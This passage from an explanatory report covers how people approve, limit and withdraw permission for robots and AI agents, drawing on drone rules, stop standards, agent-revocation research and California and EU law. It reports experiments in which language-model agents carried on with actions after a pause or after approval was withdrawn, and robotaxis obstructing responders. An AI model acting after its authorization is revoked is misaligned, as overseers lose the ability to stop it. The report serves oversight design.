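Some designs, such as SRT-H, a hierarchical surgical system that learns by imitation, keep a step that people can read by using instructions in language. A surgeon could perhaps approve "place the next stitch" on a system like that, but the words don't specify where the needle will go in. The robot could mark the entry point on the screen and hold the needle still until the surgeon agrees. If the tissue then moved too far from the marked point, the approval would lapse. This would work however the robot had chosen the point.

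### Drones that leave their approved path

Traffic management for drones, or unmanned aircraft systems (UAS), has the most developed rules for changed plans. ASTM's *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability* (F3548, 2021) describes how the companies that coordinate drone flights should share their plans. Each flight has an "operational intent", a series of airspace blocks, each with a start and end time. The drone may move about inside its blocks, so the operational intent doesn't fix an exact route.

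A block has to be large enough for the drone to stay inside it for a specified share of the flight, so its size depends on how accurately the drone can follow its path. A block that is too large wastes airspace that others could use.

Every flight is always in one of five states. The last column of the table applies them to the hospital robot.

| State | Drone | Robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The service has checked the planned blocks against other flights | The nurse has signed the permission |
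| Activated | The flight has begun, inside its blocks | The robot is carrying P1 within its scope |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its blocks, or its position reports have stopped | The robot has left the corridor, or the monitor has lost track of it |
| Contingent | The drone can no longer keep to its plan | The permission is over, and the robot heads for a safe state |
| Ended | The drone has finished with the airspace | Someone has received P1, or it is back at the pharmacy |

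The Nonconforming state is the most useful idea here because it lets the service respond to a serious deviation without immediately ending the drone's permission to fly. The service adds blocks that show where the stray drone might go and warns nearby flights. If the drone was blown off course by a gust, for example, it can return to Activated and continue its flight once it is back inside its original blocks, or inside a revised set that the service has checked against other flights.

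If the drone stays outside its original blocks for too long, it becomes Contingent. The operator can also declare it Contingent immediately, for example after losing control. After that, the flight can only end. This seems right, even if the drone recovers, because the service has by then deleted the original blocks and other drones may have planned routes through them.

ASTM also gives every version of a flight's plan a unique number, so services can tell whether they have the latest one. ASTM estimates that coordinating flights in advance makes mid-air collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, depending mainly on how many drones take part and how often they stray.

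The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2021/664* (2021) sets out how drone operators get authorization to fly, which the standard doesn't provide. It applies in areas that an EU country has designated as "U-space". Before each flight, the operator sends a request with the drone's serial number, its path through space and time, and what it will do if it loses its radio link. A certified service provider accepts the request if the path doesn't cross another authorized flight at the same time, and specifies how far the drone may deviate. Just before take-off, the operator must ask the provider to activate the authorization.

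Under the regulation, an operator who can't stay within the permitted deviation must request a new authorization. The provider must keep checking existing authorizations against new airspace restrictions and crewed aircraft, especially any in an emergency. It can change or withdraw an authorization at any point in the flight, and must tell the operator if it changes one.

The regulation gives no figure for the permitted deviation, so the provider decides. An automatic alert when a drone exceeds the limit is compulsory only in countries that require that service. The regulation also doesn't specify how long an operator may take to get back within the limit before needing a new authorization, whereas F3548 has a time-out. According to ASTM's *Revision of F3548-21 Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM)*, EU guidance names the standard as a possible way to comply, and a revision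 is under way to close gaps between the standard and the regulation.

Neither text covers an action whose effect differs from its description. The EU request form doesn't cover cargo, so a drone that carried the wrong medicine along the right path would comply fully. The rules are a good model for what should happen to a permission when the plan changes, but software makes most of these decisions, so the rules provide no evidence about how well people judge such changes.

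### Approving in stages

In staged authorization, an early approval lets the machine prepare and a later one covers the step that matters most. The EU's drone rules, for example, require authorization beforehand and activation at take-off. The pig operations similarly separated approval of the plan from approval of each needle firing. For P1, the nurse's signature could let the robot collect the package and drive to Station 101, where it would need a second confirmation to open the drawer.

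The later confirmation can be very narrow because the robot's next action is fully specified by then. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system for software agents that ties the user's approval to a standardized description of one operation. A separate program holds the passwords and carries out only the matching operation. Three 2026 papers, by Weng, Santos-Grueiro, and Xu and colleagues, take related approaches. Between them, they bind an approval to the action the user saw, check that the evidence is still fresh, and prevent the approval from being used again.

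The drawback is that any change to the action voids the whole approval. *Authorization Closure Graph* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to keep the parts that are still valid. In one example, a user approves flights for passengers A and B, then changes B's travel date. The system cancels its choice of flight for B but keeps everything the user approved for A. If B's new flight costs $120 and the user had set a $100 limit, the system asks the user only about B's limit.

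The system stores each approval and each fact as a node in a graph, with arrows to whatever depends on it. Each node has a version number. When a node changes, the system recalculates only what is downstream of it. The system also records the versions it used to authorize an action, compares them with the current versions just before the action, and holds the action back if any have changed.

The researchers tested the system on cases in which permissions or facts changed after the agent proposed an action. They limited how many missing approvals or facts each method could ask for.

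| Method | Cases with an unsafe action | Completed safely with 4 answers | Completed safely with 16 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse the old approval | 702 | 25% | 25% |
| Approve the action but not its consequences | 351 | 58% | 63% |
| Start again from nothing | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| Ask for every missing item | 0 | 69% | 92% |
| Ask only for what the change requires | 0 | 92% | 100% |

(The unsafe cases are from the test with up to four answers.)

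The second row shows a risk in systems where approval covers one exact action and nothing else: the action can match the approval and still have a consequence the approver didn't know about. A user could approve a payment that uses up a $500 voucher on a $348 fare without being told that they will lose the remaining $152. Similarly, a nurse could approve a longer route for P1 without realizing that the package will arrive warm.

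Starting from scratch was as safe as asking selectively, but it ran out of answers before finishing many of the tasks. The answers in this test followed fixed rules and were always right for the case. In practice, approval fatigue could increase the advantage of asking less often.

Wang and colleagues also ran the system on ordinary airline and shop tasks with three language models and simulated customers. Tasks with an unsafe action fell from 75 to 8 out of 492. On the airline tasks, the full system had 6 unsafe cases out of 150, while versions that cancelled every approval after a change, asked for every missing item, or did both had 16 to 21. It isn't obvious why cancelling more approvals would make an agent less safe, so some of that difference may be luck.

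For a robot, drawing the dependency graph would be the difficult part, because somebody has to specify that the medicine's temperature depends on the length of the route. If that link is missing, the system will keep an approval it should have cancelled. A version number also changes only when something updates the record, so it will stay the same when a trolley rolls into the corridor and nobody records it.

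### Small changes that add up

Asking for approval again after every change takes time and adds to approval fatigue, but asking too rarely lets the robot drift from the plan a person approved. In the pig experiments, STAR took an average of 8.5 minutes to make three plans, or nearly three minutes each, while the animal was under anaesthetic. A tolerance of 1 millimetre would have caused more of these delays, often for shifts that the tool could handle.

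A sensible tolerance can still miss drift if the robot measures from the wrong starting point. In the 2022 version of STAR, the robot compares each new picture with the one it took after the operator's approval. In the version by Kam and colleagues, it compares the tissue with its position at the previous stitch and averages over $m$ landmarks, of which there were six:

$$D_k = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \lVert l_i^k - l_i^{k-1} \rVert$$

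Here $l_i^k$ is the position of landmark $i$ after stitch $k$. The robot makes a new plan if $D_k$ is more than 5 millimetres.

If the tissue slides 2 millimetres in the same direction after every stitch, the 2022 rule requires a new plan after the second stitch, when the total reaches 4 millimetres. The 2023 rule never requires one, because each step is only 2 millimetres, even though the tissue has moved a centimetre after five stitches. Averaging can also hide a large movement. If one landmark moved 25 millimetres and the other five stayed still, the average would be about 4.2 millimetres.

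The 2023 rule may have had a good reason, since each stitch is supposed to pull the two edges together and measuring from the start could trigger a new plan when the operation was going well. The better fix would be to predict how far each stitch should move the tissue and measure deviations from that prediction. The person who approved each step might also have noticed the drift, although gradual changes are easy to miss.

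Random movements add up more slowly than steady ones. If the tissue moves 1 millimetre in a random direction after each stitch, it will typically take nine stitches to end up 3 millimetres away, compared with three stitches if it always moves the same way. A robot that measures movement from the tissue's position at approval can handle both cases without having to distinguish between them.

Approvals can also drift through a series of small changes. Suppose the nurse agrees to a different corridor for P1, then to a deadline of 14:45, then to a colleague's signature, then to Station 103. The nurse might have refused the final version if the robot had proposed it at the start, so each new request should list every difference from the original permission as well as the latest change.

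Frequent deviations may also mean that the permission is badly written. ASTM has services track how well each operator keeps to its plans over many flights, because an operator whose drone is often outside the blocks may have drawn them wrongly or misjudged what the drone can do. A hospital could track its robots in the same way. If robot 7 has to ask about the same linen trolley every afternoon, someone should widen the permitted path or move the trolley.

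## How is approval withdrawn from a robot that is already moving?

In the hospital example, a doctor cancels the prescription at 14:05, while robot 7 is in the corridor with P1. The robot's plan and surroundings have not changed, and its permission runs until 14:30, so it will complete the delivery unless someone withdraws the permission. Withdrawal can involve four separate acts, and a person who presses "stop" may not know which the button performs.

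| Act | For robot 7 | What can go wrong if nobody does the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel the permission | The hospital's server marks it as revoked | The robot keeps driving until its gate hears about it |
| Block new actions | The gate refuses to unlock the drawer | The robot still finishes the drive it has begun |
| Halt the current motion | The wheels brake | Someone presses "resume" and the delivery continues |
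| Repair what the robot did | A nurse takes P1 back to the pharmacy | The robot collects P1 and tries again |

If a child runs in front of the robot, stopping the wheels comes before dealing with the records. For the cancelled prescription, the robot needs to turn round and take P1 back, which it can do without stopping.

What a withdrawal can achieve depends on how far the job has progressed. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a software agent's access to data blocks future reads but can't recall information the agent has already delivered. With P1, a withdrawal before the pharmacist loads the drawer leaves nothing to repair. If the robot is already in the corridor, it has to make a return trip, and after the delivery somebody has to find the package. Once the patient has swallowed the tablets, withdrawing the robot's permission no longer helps, and a doctor may have to treat the patient.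 Automatic rollback isn't dependable either, since it worked only about half the time in the simulation by Qin and colleagues.

### From the nurse's tablet to the wheels

Suppose a nurse presses "cancel" on a tablet. The tablet sends a message to the hospital's server, which revokes the permission and notifies the gate on the robot. The gate rejects further requests and signals the controller to abort the drive. The controller clears its queued movements and calculates how to brake. The motor drives (the electronics that feed current to each motor) then slow the wheels.

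Each step takes time. Plausible figures might be 200 milliseconds for the network, 100 for the gate, 130 for a batch of movements already under way and 70 for the drives, or half a second in total. By the formula from the warehouse example, without its safety margin, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second and braking at 1.5 metres per second squared travels

$$1.5 \times 0.5 + \frac{1.5^2}{2 \times 1.5} = 0.75 + 0.75 = 1.5 \text{ metres}$$

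before it stops. That leaves out the nurse. If it takes the nurse one second to notice a problem and press the button, the robot covers another 1.5 metres.

Driving more slowly shortens the stopping distance more than braking harder does. At half the speed, the robot travels only 0.56 metres after the button press. At the original speed with twice the braking, it still travels 1.13 metres, and braking that hard could tip over a tall robot.

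The delay is much longer if the cancellation reaches only the planner. If the controller already had ten seconds of driving queued, the robot would go another 15 metres after the planner had stopped. One remedy is to label every command with the version of the permission that authorised it, so that the controller can reject commands issued under an old version, much as Spot rejects commands from an old lease.

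An emergency stop button on the robot's body can bypass most of these steps. A button wired directly to the safety circuit of the motor drives works even when the network, planner and gate have all failed.

### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, divides stops into three categories. Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* lists the same three categories from the equivalent American standard.

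| Category | Power to the motors | Robot 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Off immediately | Coasts, unless a mechanical brake engages |
| 1 | On during braking, then off | Brakes, then goes dead |
| 2 | On during and after braking | Brakes, then holds its position |

Schneider Electric, which makes industrial controls, describes category 0 as an "uncontrolled stop". If friction alone slowed robot 7, at 0.3 metres per second squared, it would coast for 3.75 metres, compared with 0.75 metres under braking. On a ramp it might not stop at all. A brake that engages whenever the power goes off solves both problems for a wheeled robot.

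SEW-EURODRIVE's *Notes on the stop categories according to EN 60204-1* matches these categories to functions inside the motor drive. Category 0 corresponds to STO (safe torque off), which keeps the motor from producing any turning force. Category 1 corresponds to SS1-t, in which the drive brakes for a set time and then applies STO.

A separate standard, ISO 13850, covers emergency stops. The original edition, ISO (1996), requires that a "single human action" be enough to trigger one. An emergency stop must be a category 0 or 1 stop, so it ends with the motors unpowered. Resetting the button must not be enough to restart the machine.

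Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems* explains that an emergency stop is a "complementary protective measure", meaning a backup rather than the main way to reduce risk. A hospital therefore shouldn't accept a weak approval gate just because the robot has an emergency stop button, which only helps if someone notices the problem in time and is close enough to press it.

An emergency stop doesn't necessarily cancel a robot's permission to act. Suppose a visitor stops robot 7 because it is about to run over a dropped handbag. A porter picks up the bag, resets the button and presses "resume". That is fine in this case, but if the visitor had stopped the robot because a patient was shouting that it had the wrong medicine, the porter might not know about the problem. It would be safer for the button to suspend the permission too, until someone with authority over the delivery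 has found out why the visitor pressed it.

### When cutting the power does harm

A stop that suits a factory press can be dangerous for a machine that needs power to stay upright or airborne, or for one that is somewhere unsafe to stop.

| Machine | If it loses power at once | First response | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing humanoid | Falls | Keep balancing and put down any load | Sitting or kneeling, then power off |
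| Drone | Drops | Hover, or move away from people | On the ground at a place chosen before the flight, rotors off |
| Surgical robot with a needle in tissue | The needle stays in while the patient breathes | Hold gently, or finish the pass | Tool out of the tissue, surgeon in control |
| Robotaxi in a junction | Blocks the junction | Clear the junction slowly | Parked out of the way of traffic |

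A standing humanoid will fall after a category 0 or 1 stop unless it sits or kneels before the power goes off. A category 2 stop keeps it standing for as long as the battery lasts. But if the robot's arm has pinned someone against a wall, that person can't wait for it to kneel. The arm should go limp immediately while the legs keep balancing, so the robot needs different stops for different parts of its body.

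Safety standards don't yet fully cover humanoid robots. IEEE (2025), the engineering association, notes in a report on humanoids that most robot standards are written for machines that are fixed in place or stable when standing still. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for personal care robots doesn't cover factories.

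ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, is meant to fill the gap. It deals with machines that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power". In June 2026, it was still a committee draft under consultation, with at least one more round of international voting to go. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project begun in January 2026 to adopt it in Europe. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply to a humanoid lifting residents in a care home.

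A drone that loses power 50 metres up hits the ground about three seconds later at up to 110 kilometres an hour. Hovering is better, but it drains the battery, and landing wherever the drone is could put it on a road. The operator therefore needs to choose landing places before take-off.

A surgical robot's best response to a stop command can change within a second. STAR's needle takes half a second to pass through the tissue, so a command sent as the needle enters and delayed by 0.3 seconds would arrive when the needle was more than halfway through. Backing out or freezing might then do more damage than finishing the pass. The surgeon and the designers have to decide before the operation how the robot should respond in each phase of a stitch, because the remaining 0.2 seconds is too short for anyone to make that decision.

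A driverless car, by contrast, is easy to stop but may stop in the wrong place. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order to Adopt*, which contains the state's rules for testing driverless cars, defines a "minimal risk condition" as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash. A car stopped across a road can meet that definition and still do harm. On 1 March 2026, a stationary Waymo in Austin blocked emergency crews on their way to a mass shooting until a police officer moved it (Land Line, *Driverless taxi keeps emergency responders from Austin shooting*, 2026).

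### Delegated tasks and queued commands

After someone withdraws a robot's permission to do a task, other machines may continue it. Suppose robot 7 was allowed to delegate and has passed P1 to robot 9. The ward's computer has scheduled a retry for 14:20 in case the delivery fails, and the lock on the medicine cupboard at Station 101 has already accepted a request to open. Stopping robot 7 would not stop robot 9, cancel the retry or keep the cupboard locked.

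The test results on this problem come from software agents, not physical robots. They are still relevant because a robot's planner may run on the same kind of software.

Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the pause, cancel and timeout functions of six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five could pause for approval before an action, but in all five the pause held up only the action that needed approval, while another action from the same step went ahead. A care robot that worked this way could raise a resident's bed while waiting for a nurse to approve lifting the resident, and the bed would already have moved if the nurse refused.

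Cancelling a task had a similar flaw, because an action could take effect after the software had reported the cancellation. Some timeouts had the same problem. When a paused task resumed, some frameworks repeated completed actions, so a robot could give a second dose.

Khan then ran real language models on unmodified frameworks. In 215 of 1,200 runs, an action went ahead despite a pause. The rate depended heavily on the task. In more natural customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw had no effect. An external gate blocked every failure Khan had measured, provided that every action went through it, and added about a millisecond per action.

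In *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, Zhu and Wang (2026) studied tasks that leave copies of their authority in queues, schedules and other agents. Their method first retires the original authorization, so that nobody can issue new permissions from it, and then puts a fence at each place where an action can take effect. The fence blocks anything that relies on the retired authorization, including requests already in a queue.

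They tested each part by scheduling an action and then trying to stop it before it took effect.

| What they did | Runs | Did the late action go ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled the task and received confirmation | 2 | Yes, both times |
| Retired the authorization, with no fence | 1 | Yes |
| Retired the authorization and added a fence | 2 | No |
| The same, then restarted the system | 1 | No |
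| The same, with an out-of-date process still running | 1 | No |

These runs were among 17 cases, all of which produced the results the researchers had specified. The sample is tiny, but more runs would add little because the tests were deterministic and designed to show which mechanism stops a late action. The tests used harmless test records instead of outside services, and they don't measure how often late actions happen in practice.

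A withdrawal can also stop too much. If robot 9 is carrying packages for two wards, cancelling one ward's delivery shouldn't stop the other's. Zhu and Wang let shared work continue only if another current authorization is sufficient by itself, so the second ward's approval would have to cover robot 9 and its route without relying on the first ward's approval.

Their system reports one of three results: the old authority can no longer cause anything, it still can, or there isn't enough evidence to know. A timeout alone never changes the result from "not enough evidence" to "can no longer cause anything". A hospital should report the status of its robots the same way. If robot 9 is in a lift and hasn't replied, the nurse's screen should show "unknown", not "stopped".

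Even the first result is limited for robots, because Zhu and Wang exclude "physical-world cessation". Their fence can establish that an arm will accept no more commands under the old permission, but someone still has to check that the arm has stopped moving.

### Checking at the moment of effect

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) places the permission check at the last point where the system can still prevent an action. The check and the action form one indivisible step, so approval cannot be withdrawn between them. The paper also examines 17 security flaws that the makers of three agent products had fixed. In 12, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval remained in force after something it depended on, such as a script or policy, had changed.

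In one software experiment, the owner withdrew approval for publication after three language models had fixed bugs and prepared to publish the result. The code passed its tests and the destination hadn't changed. A service that checked only the destination published all 12 changes despite the withdrawal, while one that checked the approval at the moment of publication published none. After 11 of the 12 refusals, the models instead published to a test site, the software equivalent of taking P1 back to the pharmacy. They had separate permission for this, and the instructions named it as a fallback.

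The experiments also show why a gate shouldn't rely on the planner to find out that approval has been withdrawn. Five models worked on tasks whose instructions stated the authorization rule. When a notice of the change arrived in time, three avoided nearly all unauthorized actions, and the other two avoided fewer. Without a notice, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked up the change.

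Publishing a file can take a single step, and releasing a drawer's lock or firing a needle takes little more. But driving down a corridor takes minutes, so the gate has to check for approval repeatedly, and withdrawing approval has no effect until the next check.

If the approval and the lock are on different computers, Santos-Grueiro has the approval service issue a reservation that covers one exact action, soon expires and is used up as the lock opens. But a nurse who withdraws permission just after the service issues a reservation may be too late to prevent that action, so a reservation for a medicine drawer should last a second or two at most.

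### When the connection fails

A robot that has lost its connection can't receive a withdrawal of approval, but approval granted as a lease still ends when the renewal signals stop. Designers have to choose how many missed signals end the lease.

Suppose the server sends a signal every second, 1% of signals get lost at random, and robot 7 is driving at 1.5 metres per second. For the second column, suppose also that the connection fails just after a signal arrives.

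| Missed signals before it brakes | Distance travelled after the connection fails | False alarms in an eight-hour shift |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.25 m | About 285 |
| 2 | 3.75 m | About 3 |
| 3 | 5.25 m | One every 35 shifts |

Even with a rule of waiting for three missed signals, a hospital with 50 such robots would still have a false alarm or two every shift. The real number would probably be higher, because signals tend to get lost in bunches, for example in lifts and behind thick walls.

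The robot could instead slow down after one missed signal and stop after three. If it slowed to 0.5 metres per second, it would travel about 2.9 metres before stopping, rather than 5.25, but it would also slow down briefly every couple of minutes.

A robot may need to respond differently to losing contact than to receiving a refusal. If the doctor cancels the prescription, robot 7 should take P1 back. If it loses its signal in a lift, it could wait for the doors to open, move to a clear spot and try to reconnect. California requires companies that want to test cars with nobody in the driver's seat to monitor the link continuously, have a backup network, and describe what the car will do if the link fails or gets worse.

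A lease also lets the server withdraw permission from a robot that never replies, by letting the lease expire. However, this works only for actions that need current permission. Zhu and Wang point out that a job another machine has already accepted may never check the permission again.

### Running out of time halfway

A permission can also expire in the middle of an action. Suppose a care robot may help a resident out of the bath until 15:00. The lift takes 60 seconds, and lowering the resident from the highest point takes another 30. The gate should block any lift that would start after 14:58:30, so that the robot has time to reverse it at any stage.

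The lift may still take longer than planned. If the deadline passes before it is finished, the robot should still be allowed to set the resident down safely, but not to continue to the bedroom. The same applies if a nurse withdraws approval halfway through the lift.

For a long job such as a delivery, the designer can choose points where the robot can safely stop and have the gate check the remaining time at each one. The gate might check before Robot 7 enters a lift or a narrow corridor, because those are bad places to run out of time.

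### Who else can withdraw permission?

People need authority to approve a robot's action, but they should need very little to halt it. A visitor who sees robot 7 about to hit someone may press the red button, even though they have no right to order medicine. A needless halt usually causes a short delay, while ignoring a justified one could break someone's leg.

It makes sense to let a bystander pause the robot and have a nurse decide what happens next. If bystanders could cancel the delivery for good, anyone could keep a patient from getting medicine.

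Patients and residents have a stronger claim to stop a robot when it is touching them. A resident who says "stop" during a lift has withdrawn consent, and the robot should set them down and wait, even if the nurse who ordered the lift wants it to continue. A patient under anaesthetic can't withdraw consent, so someone else in the operating theatre needs an easy way to stop the robot.

Emergency services sometimes need to remove permission from a whole fleet at once. Under California's rules, an emergency official can send a driverless car company a message that identifies an area by address, coordinates or similar means. These officials include dispatchers, police officers and first responders, according to FindLaw's copy of the underlying statute. Since 1 July 2026, the company has had two minutes from receiving the message to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The clause names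 cars with testing permits, but Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, describes the duty as applying to autonomous fleets in general.

The two minutes are for sending the order, and the cars may take longer to leave the area. A car at 40 kilometres an hour covers 1.3 kilometres in two minutes, so it could drive into the area before it receives the order. Officials can allow for this by drawing the area larger than the fire.

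The exclusion lasts for as long as the official specifies, and the official can extend it. In an earlier draft, California DMV (2026) had the exclusion last until the agency that ordered it reopened the area. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that commenters thought this went beyond the statute, and the department agreed. Under the final rule, if a busy official forgets to extend the exclusion, cars may return while firefighters are still at work. The draft carried the opposite risk, that an official would forget to reopen the area and cars would keep avoiding an empty street.

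Sometimes emergency crews need a stopped car to move, as in Austin. The rules therefore also require a company testing passenger cars without drivers to have remote staff who can immobilize a car, move it as an official directs, or let the official move it. Staff must answer the emergency line within 30 seconds. That would be much faster than the 53-minute wait during San Francisco's blackout, and faster than the waits of up to three minutes that officials described in Jalopnik's *Waymo's Confusion Around Emergency Vehicles Is Only Getting Worse*. California will also fine companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes (Moon, 2026, *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*). The duties with shorter deadlines matter more, because half an hour is a long time for an ambulance to wait.

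A regulator can withdraw permission for longer. On 11 November 2026, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three robotaxis had entered an active construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass police cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. These incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and corrective work that followed similar incidents in May.

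The department called the cars an "imminent hazard". Its rules use this term when severe injury is substantially likely unless the department restricts operations before it finishes investigating, so it can withdraw permission before it has a full explanation.

The California DMV's order removed only part of Waymo's permission. The cars can still use surface streets, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), and Waymo can test on freeways with a specialist behind the wheel. The order has no expiry date and stays in force until Waymo shows the department that its fixes work. A car already on a freeway when an order like this takes effect should leave by the next exit, because stopping in its lane would create a new hazard.

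## What do laws and safety standards require?

Most laws on robots govern which machines a company may sell or operate and require that somebody can supervise or stop them, but they rarely require a person to approve an individual action. When the California DMV barred Waymo from freeways, for example, it withdrew permission for a kind of driving, not for a particular journey. The table compares five regimes for civilian machines.

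| Regime | Approve, supervise or stop? | Scope | Expiry | Withdrawal | Changed plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Supervise and stop; approve only for remote biometric identification | The system's intended purpose | None | Override, or halt in a safe state | Overseer must be able to detect anomalies |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Supervise and stop | "Defined task and movement space" | Only for remote-controlled machines, which stop if a signal lapses | Stop, including linked machines | Deliberate restart after a significant change, except in automatic mode |
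| ISO 10218:2025, industrial robots | Stop; sometimes a switch that a worker must hold | Limits set at installation | When the worker releases the switch | Emergency and protective stops | Not framed in terms of plans |
| California, driverless cars | Supervise and stop; advise when the car asks | Roads, speeds, weather and hours in the permit | Testing permits need renewal | State can restrict or suspend the permit | Company applies to modify the permit |
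| EU medical devices | Approve the device, not its actions | The device's intended purpose | Device certificates expire | Assessor can suspend the certificate | Significant design changes need a new assessment |

Every regime limits what a robot may do, but a manufacturer or regulator sets those limits once for a whole model or fleet. The nurse in the hospital example instead sets them for one package on one afternoon. Whether a robot needs such case-by-case permission is mostly up to its manufacturer or the organization that uses it.

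### The AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, and it sets strict requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseer must be able to monitor the system, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and press a stop button or use a similar control that brings the system to "a halt in a safe state". The reference to a safe state suits robots well, because stopping a robot isn't always safe.

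An overseer could have all of these powers without ever seeing a plan before the robot carries it out. Article 14 requires confirmation beforehand in only one case, remote biometric identification, which means recognizing people from a distance, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. A security robot that recognized a banned visitor would presumably have to wait for both of them before it blocked the door. (There is an exception for policing and border control where the law considers two checks disproportionate.)

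Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses too much on providers, the companies that develop or sell AI systems, and so doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. That seems right for robots, since a manufacturer can do little if a care home sends one worker 200 requests a shift. Requiring awareness is also a weak safeguard, because a person can know about automation bias and still approve a dangerous command. The word "effectively" gives regulators a stronger basis for checking oversight. They could ask a company to plant known errors and report how many its overseers catch, although the article doesn't require this.

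Article 14 doesn't apply yet. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", postponed it because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses, such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, which are delays of 16 and 12 months.

The same amendment moved machinery, which includes most robots, into the part of the Act that already covered cars and aircraft, where Article 14 doesn't apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP, a French workplace-risk organization, explains that manufacturers therefore shouldn't have to assess the same robot under two laws, but will still have to meet the requirements for high-risk AI.

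Much depends on which parts of a robot count as high-risk. Under the product route, the main candidates are safety components, which the amended definition describes as components meant to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. An approval gate that uses AI to look for hazards, like SafeGate, clearly has that purpose. It is less clear whether the planner it checks is a safety component. The preamble to the amendment says that AI meant solely for automation or convenience has no safety function, and a planner that tidies kitchens fits that description. But its failure can endanger people, for example if it leaves a knife beside a toddler. It would be perverse for the law to regulate the gate more strictly than the planner, but a manufacturer could reasonably argue that it does.

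Models already on sale also get a grace period. If a company lawfully sells one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new rules until it significantly changes the design. A surgical robot that first went on sale in July 2028 could be exempt from Article 14 for years, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Companies often update robots' software, so the length of the exemption will depend largely on whether a new planner counts as a significant change.

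### A supervisor who can start, stop and park

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so for up to 18 months it may govern robots without the extra AI requirements. It contains more that is relevant to approval than the AI Act does. The text that the Council of the European Union published in 2023 includes a rule for autonomous mobile machinery, meaning machines that travel and work without an operator constantly involved. Where relevant, these machines must have a "supervisory function" that sends information and alerts to a remote supervisor. The machine must not be able to operate when this function is inactive.

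Through this function, the supervisor can only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only when they can see its working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are working. If robot 7 asked whether it could deliver P2 instead of P1, the supervisor couldn't answer through this function, so the hospital would need a separate channel to the nurse. This division is sensible because a safety supervisor shouldn't change prescriptions. The machine must also perform its own safety functions while it follows a supervisor's order, so a mistaken "start" shouldn't cause it to hit someone.

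The regulation describes supervision as "non permanent", so supervisors don't have to watch constantly. Under a separate clause on ergonomics, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration". This is a reasonable response to the old problem of operators with great responsibility and very little to do, but it makes supervision depend on the alerts. The rule sets no deadline for answering an alert and no limit on how many machines a supervisor may have.

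Some other clauses resemble parts of a permission. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour (roughly, those that learn) must not act beyond their defined task and movement space. This limit is strict for a robot that stacks boxes in one aisle. But if a manufacturer defined a humanoid's task as "household chores", the limit would be as loose as the approval of a goal, because it would allow nearly any action that could be described as housework.

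Where relevant, these machines must also communicate their planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", in a way that operators can understand, but they don't have to wait for a reply. A clause on controls comes closer to requiring approval. If one control can trigger several different actions, the machine must clearly display the action it is about to perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation. This clause fits a tablet on which "yes" can mean lift, lower or deliver, though the drafters were probably thinking of buttons on a press.

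The rule on changed conditions requires a person to start the machine deliberately, and to do so again after any stoppage or significant change in the operating conditions. But a machine in automatic mode may restart or change its conditions by itself as long as this isn't hazardous. An embodied agent will be in automatic mode nearly all the time, so the exception covers most of the cases that matter. Whether a person must start the machine again for a new plan then depends on whether the plan is hazardous, and planners have done poorly at judging this.

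The regulation is better on withdrawal. When machines are designed to work together, their stop controls must also stop related equipment if its continued operation may be dangerous. If robots 7 and 9 are parts of one system, stopping one may require stopping the other. Remote-controlled machines must stop automatically if they don't detect a "validation signal" within a set time, much like the leases described earlier.

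### Industrial robots

ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. A standard isn't a law, but following one is often the easiest way for a manufacturer to show that a machine complies with the law. According to ANSI, the American standards institute, the main changes in the latest edition, from 2025, include new requirements on operating modes and cybersecurity, and rules for robots that work alongside people.

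According to IBF Solutions, a machine-safety company, the standard requires three safety functions: an emergency stop, a protective stop (which a sensor such as a light curtain can trigger) and a reduced speed of at most 250 millimetres per second. The sample permission for a factory arm in HDP-P happens to use the same speed.

A fourth function, enabling, is required only under certain conditions. It is usually a switch that a worker holds while standing near the robot, for example to teach it a movement. Letting go withdraws permission to move, and the robot makes a protective stop. The worker can't use the switch to approve a particular movement, but is close enough to see what the robot does.

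The standard also sets a default level of reliability for each function. The protective stop has to reach "performance level d", which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours (about 114 years) of continuous running. The emergency stop has a slightly lower default.

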